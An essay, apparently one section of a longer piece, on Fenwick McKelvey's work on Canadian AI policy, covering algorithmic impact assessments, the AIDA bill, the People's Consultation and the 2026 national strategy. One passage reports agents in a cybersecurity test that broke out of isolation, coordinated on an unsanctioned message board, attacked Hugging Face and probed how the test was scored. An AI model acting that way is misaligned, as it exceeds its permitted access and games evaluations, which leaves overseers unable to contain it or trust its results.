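Policy documents are well suited to testing the second and third findings, since anyone can check whether a strategy mentions Indigenous data. The first finding is partly a claim about cause, which documents alone can't settle. They can show that heavy investment coincided with weak criticism, but the criticism might have been weak anyway, for example because few people outside the field had used the technology. Interviews with officials and potential critics would help, as would a comparison with a country that spent much less.

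### The algorithmic impact assessment

One of the report's chapters deals with the federal government's algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire for departments that want to automate decisions such as who qualifies for a benefit. McKelvey had already published an article with M. MacDonald in 2019 on how the government involved the public in developing the assessment. Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle au sein du gouvernement canadien* summarises that article in French.

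The department answers questions about the system's design, its algorithm, the type of decision, the likely impact and the data. The answers produce a numerical risk score (World Privacy Forum, 2024), which places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at higher levels must meet stricter requirements.

In Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, McKelvey described two criticisms of the tool, that a questionnaire may be too weak to evaluate a system properly and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. These problems make each other worse, because if the department that wants the system also fills in the form, a generous reading of a few questions could lower both the score and the safeguards. Early compliance was also poor. *The Globe and Mail* reported at the time that the government had received only one completed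 assessment, from the Treasury Board, the body responsible for the tool.

The government has since revised it. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers can come from outside organisations or an advisory board, and they should disclose conflicts of interest. Departments should also consult the groups a system affects where possible. Peer review partly meets the first criticism, since someone other than the department looks at the system. The government has kept the form, and its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) covers fifteen sections, from the reasons for automation to privacy protections.

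### What AI researchers think of their own field

The third Canadian report, *Sciences et dissonances* (2024), examines how researchers in computing, health and the social sciences understand AI and its place in Canada. Chartier-Edwards and Grenier wrote it with colleagues, again including McKelvey and Roberge.

The team found that the researchers disagreed about what "artificial intelligence" means and that this confusion affected their work. Many had trouble getting enough money, data and computing power in a field that large American companies dominate. The team saw a wide gap between the success story that Canadian governments and media tell about AI and the situation of the people it is supposed to describe. Disinformation was one of the few problems that nearly everyone agreed on, at least superficially.

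This complicates the first report, in which computer scientists appeared as the field's main promoters. Some of the scientists quoted as optimists may have had doubts that didn't reach the newspapers. But researchers who say they lack computing power stand to gain if the government buys more of it, so their complaints need checking against budgets and actual use.

McKelvey's main joint project of 2025 and 2026 is the recipe collection *Many, Many Machine Agencies*.

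## What does McKelvey say about AI risk and Canadian AI policy?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to be included in the newspaper study. By April 2023, McKelvey was arguing in public about how people should discuss ChatGPT.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The many signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist whose research helped start the current wave of AI. McKelvey replied in April with an article in The Conversation.

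McKelvey's main complaint was that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, was distracting people from privacy, copyright, labour and the concentration of power in a few companies. He thought the debate swung between existential risk and technical detail, which left little room for ordinary politics. He also warned that haste would favour large firms.

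The warning about haste is a good argument against rushed legislation, since big companies have lawyers and lobbyists ready and community groups don't. It is a weaker argument against the pause itself, which would have slowed the few companies able to train such models. It is also a little unfair to call the letter a distraction, because the institute raised propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside loss of control. The institute also objected to unelected technology leaders making these decisions, an objection McKelvey could have endorsed.

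He also defined longtermism as a belief about AI, whereas philosophers usually mean the ethical view that the long-run future matters a great deal, perhaps more than anything else. A longtermist can think AI is harmless and worry about pandemics. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years can want to prevent it for the sake of people alive now. Rebutting longtermism therefore doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

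McKelvey's weakest claim in hindsight is that ChatGPT was "obviously not a path to superintelligence." Plenty of computer scientists would have agreed with him in 2023, but language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have since gone much further than his claim implied they could. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a new method for a famous logic problem, finding out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. The method refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture widely believed by computer scientists that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance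 Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026).

Controlling AI has become a practical problem too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Neither case amounts to superintelligence, but both make the word "obviously" hard to justify.

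This greatly weakens McKelvey's case for giving superintelligence less attention, which depends on superintelligence being unlikely or far off. His points about privacy, copyright, labour and corporate power don't depend on that assumption. If anything, they become more pressing as the models improve, because a system that can do more of people's work gives its owner more power over them.

### The opposing case

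David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and the Mila research institute, argued before the House of Commons ethics committee that people should worry about human extinction from AI. He said that companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. Developers create their systems through training and don't understand how those systems work. Safety tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers therefore try to give systems the right goals, but they can do this only approximately. Krueger thinks even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take resources that people need to survive.

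He estimated that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody intervened. He wanted every country, including Canada, to make slowing or pausing AI development its first foreign policy priority. One way to enforce a pause would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he argued is possible because so few companies are involved.

The five-year figure is a personal estimate. He also made a very strong prediction, that no amount of investment will solve the control problem in the foreseeable future, and offered little support for it beyond the failure of a decade of research. The Hugging Face attack does fit his general warning on a small scale, because METR found that agents meant to be isolated had worked together anyway.

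Krueger also remembers the debate differently. He said that for most of his time in the field, researchers treated extinction as taboo and feared for their careers if they raised it. The open discussion McKelvey objected to began only in 2023, when Krueger initiated a public statement, signed by Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers, that put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Krueger's and McKelvey's views on political power are closer than they sound. Krueger expects that even if companies keep control of superintelligence, AI systems will make decisions too quickly for people to take part. McKelvey worries more about the companies and politicians behind the systems. But neither's remedy would solve the other's problem, because the same few companies would still own the models after a pause, and a good privacy law wouldn't make a superintelligent system controllable.

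### AIDA and the case for starting again

Canada already had an AI bill before Parliament when the pause letter came out. The government had proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which was otherwise mostly about consumer privacy. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left many details to later regulations.

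The lack of consultation bothered many people besides McKelvey. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House industry committee that racing ahead without consultation was the wrong way to regulate something that affects everyone. He said the government had also worked out its guardrails for generative AI in private over a summer and then rushed them out.

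In April 2024, Redden and McKelvey objected in The Conversation that AIDA wouldn't apply to the government, despite the 303 uses of AI on the register that Redden's team had compiled. They pointed out that the European Union's AI Act and the White House's executive order both covered public institutions. (President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.) They also repeated the governance report's complaints about gaps in policy and called past consultations "largely theatrical".

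The government could answer that its 2019 directive already required departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments, but Redden and McKelvey had found only 18 published assessments. Comparing that number with the 303 listed tools may overstate non-compliance, because the directive covers automated decisions about people and many of the tools may do something else. Without a complete register, though, nobody outside government can tell which tools should have had an assessment.

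That is the best argument for the register Redden and McKelvey proposed. An independent public body would maintain it, and advocates want each entry to include a system's audit results, the data it uses and its purpose. Amsterdam, Helsinki, New York and Nantes already had registers of some kind. Redden and McKelvey admitted that the register they had compiled themselves was limited, since they could list only what they could find in public.

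They also examined the $2.4 billion for AI that the prime minister had announced that month. By their count, only 4% of it, or roughly $100 million, would go to AI's social impacts, including "vague existential risks", help for workers who might lose their jobs, and a new AI and data commissioner. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article. If fear of superintelligence had been crowding out other concerns in Ottawa, existential risks should have received more than a fraction of that 4%. The governance report's explanation, that Canada treats AI as industrial policy, fits the budget much better.

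Redden and McKelvey wanted Parliament to split AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27 and send it back for consultation and redrafting. Parliament did neither, and the whole bill, including its privacy reforms, died when the session ended in January 2025 at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. The privacy reforms might have had a better chance if Parliament had taken their advice.

More than a year after critics got rid of the AIDA bill, Canada still had no enforceable AI law, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, writes in The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026) that AIDA, for all its flaws, contained some clear requirements for companies and would have made them disclose information to the public.

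### Thirty days, or five months

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the new minister for AI, announced a task force and a 30-day "sprint" to shape the next national strategy. McKelvey wrote about it that autumn for *The Hill Times*, an Ottawa politics newspaper. He probably wrote the article with Joanna Redden and Renee Sieber, a McGill University geographer, since the newspaper's author pages for all three carry the same photograph and caption.

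McKelvey also helped to organise against the sprint. In an email titled *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, McKelvey (2025) asked other communication scholars to sign a joint letter calling thirty days unreasonably short. He wrote that the sprint did nothing about the lack of meaningful public engagement that his own research had documented. For people who couldn't meet the government's deadline, he added, "We are also setting up a parallel civil society process."

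The signatories wanted the deadline moved to 2 February 2026 and a more representative task force, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation on AI* (2025). More than 40 organisations and 120 individuals signed at first, and the total later reached 275. A large group of Black scholars made a similar complaint in a separate letter, after which the government hurriedly added a Black law student to the task force, according to legal scholar Teresa Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*.

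The government kept its deadline and still received more than 11,000 submissions. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, reports that officials then used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify common themes in 64,600 responses. The larger number probably counts answers to each of the 26 questions separately. Some automation is reasonable with that much text, but a model that understates disagreement could make the public look more united than it is. Officials could test for this by having people read a random sample and comparing their findings with the models' output.

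The civil society process became the People's Consultation on AI, which launched on 21 January 2026. ICLMG's launch statement, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), quotes McKelvey among many supporters. He said that "AI's real existential threat is to democracy itself" and that a government would lose its legitimacy if it didn't take public participation seriously. He had borrowed the vocabulary of the people he criticised in 2023 and applied it to the problem he cares about most. The line is an effective slogan, but it doesn't show that the other existential threat is unreal.

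The organisers published guides for people with different levels of knowledge and encouraged local "micro-consultations". They extended the deadline by about a week, to 23 March. On 30 March Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer and senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, sent the submissions on the working group's behalf to the prime minister and other ministers.

Future of Good counted 65 of them. Several mentioned job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. Another group proposed taxing companies that benefit from AI. Others brought up the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had shut down the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activities but hadn't told the police.

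Marita (2026), who took part in one of the 12 micro-consultations, browsed some of the other submissions and noticed that governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright came up repeatedly. Agreement among 65 self-selected submissions is weak evidence of what Canadians think, especially since the organisers launched the process as a protest. But the submissions are online, so anyone can check a summary against them.

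No such summary was ready by early June, when McKelvey said that he and his colleagues were "just analyzing the results". Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, lists a public report as one of the intended outcomes.

### AI for All

The government released its AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The next day, *The Walrus* published McKelvey's response alongside those of other experts from universities, business and civil society. He argued that hype makes the strategy hard even to interpret, because the people the public relies on to explain AI are often selling it. He took the idea from the media theorist Andrew Wernick, who wrote about a "promotional culture" in which every message increasingly doubles as an advertisement.

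McKelvey's evidence was his LinkedIn feed, where the people praising the strategy were those who stood to benefit from it. One person's feed is a poor sample, especially on a site people use to promote themselves professionally. He does know the AI community, having co-directed Concordia's Applied AI Institute until earlier that year. But not everyone with a stake in AI praised the strategy without reservation. The other contributors to The Walrus were mostly critical, and Sheldon Fernandez, who used to run an AI company, praised the government's diagnosis but found the plan short on specifics.

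McKelvey's most concrete argument is that Canada's "sovereign" data centres will run American software on American hardware. He wrote that Canada will contribute only the oil and gas burnt to power them, supplemented by electricity from the grid.

Officials concede much of the first point in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), acknowledging that nearly all AI chips are made abroad and that foreign companies own and control most of the available data centres and cloud services. Canada's commercial users will need an estimated 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, much of it from very large operators that serve both Canadian and foreign customers. The sovereign partnerships still under negotiation would supply 0.85 gigawatts by then, about 15% of the total. Officials use "sovereign" mainly to mean that Canadians will run the facilities under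 Canadian law. This could protect sensitive data from a foreign government without making Canada any less dependent on American chips.

The phrase "all Canada will contribute" is an overstatement, because Cohere, a Toronto company, builds its own language models, and the government plans a public supercomputer and $700 million in computing support for smaller businesses.

Whether he is right about oil and gas depends on the province. According to the Government of Canada, more than 83% of the country's electricity comes from renewable and low-emission sources, and a data centre running on Quebec hydropower would use very little oil or gas. But Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, writes in The Walrus that the planned Wonder Valley centre in Alberta will run on natural gas and that the province exempted it from an environmental impact assessment.

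McKelvey's example is his hometown of Saint John, New Brunswick, where he says a developer will flatten 200 acres of spruce forest for a data centre. The Narwhal, a Canadian environmental magazine, reports that the project would use about 390 megawatts, more than a tenth of the province's energy demand, and become one of the province's largest carbon emitters. Provincial and city leaders say it will bring jobs and revenue, but McKelvey couldn't tell what jobs those would be. The government's forecast of up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 concerns businesses adopting AI across the economy, while a town deciding on a data centre needs figures for that building.

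He also wrote that the strategy "needed to protect the project of democracy" and failed to. The government promises new privacy and online safety laws and protection for elections against AI-enabled misinformation. It doesn't promise a replacement for AIDA, and Attard-Frost describes the framework for AI as largely voluntary. As in 2024, safety gets far less money than adoption and growth. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets $50 million, while expanded computing support, regional adoption programmes and a fund for growing technology companies get a combined $1.7 billion. Krueger would also dislike the strategy, since the government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034.

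McKelvey found the participants in the People's Consultation pragmatic and wrote, "I do not hear these voices in the strategy." His criticism is partly right. The strategy's promised rules on privacy and chatbot safety match some of what participants asked for, though the government had other reasons to propose them. But the strategy omits the mandatory human rights assessments participants wanted, and Khoo points out that the term "human rights" never appears in it.

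McKelvey and the government disagree most about public distrust of AI. The government reports that 36% of Canadians think AI is harmful to society and 34% think it is good, and that Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI. It treats low trust and low literacy as the main obstacles to adoption and offers free training. McKelvey thinks Canadians distrust AI because they can see who stands to gain from it, and he accuses the strategy's promoters of "gaslighting a genuine national skepticism". More training might help people who find the tools confusing, but it would do little to win over those who understand them and object to who owns them.

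The same survey is also awkward for McKelvey because half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The scepticism he defends therefore includes much of the fear he called a distraction in 2023. If public concerns about data centres and corporate power deserve attention, this fear does too.

The Government of Canada has also asked for views on the narrower subject of AI transparency. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a consultation paper, invites comments on any AI transparency issue that matters to Canadians.
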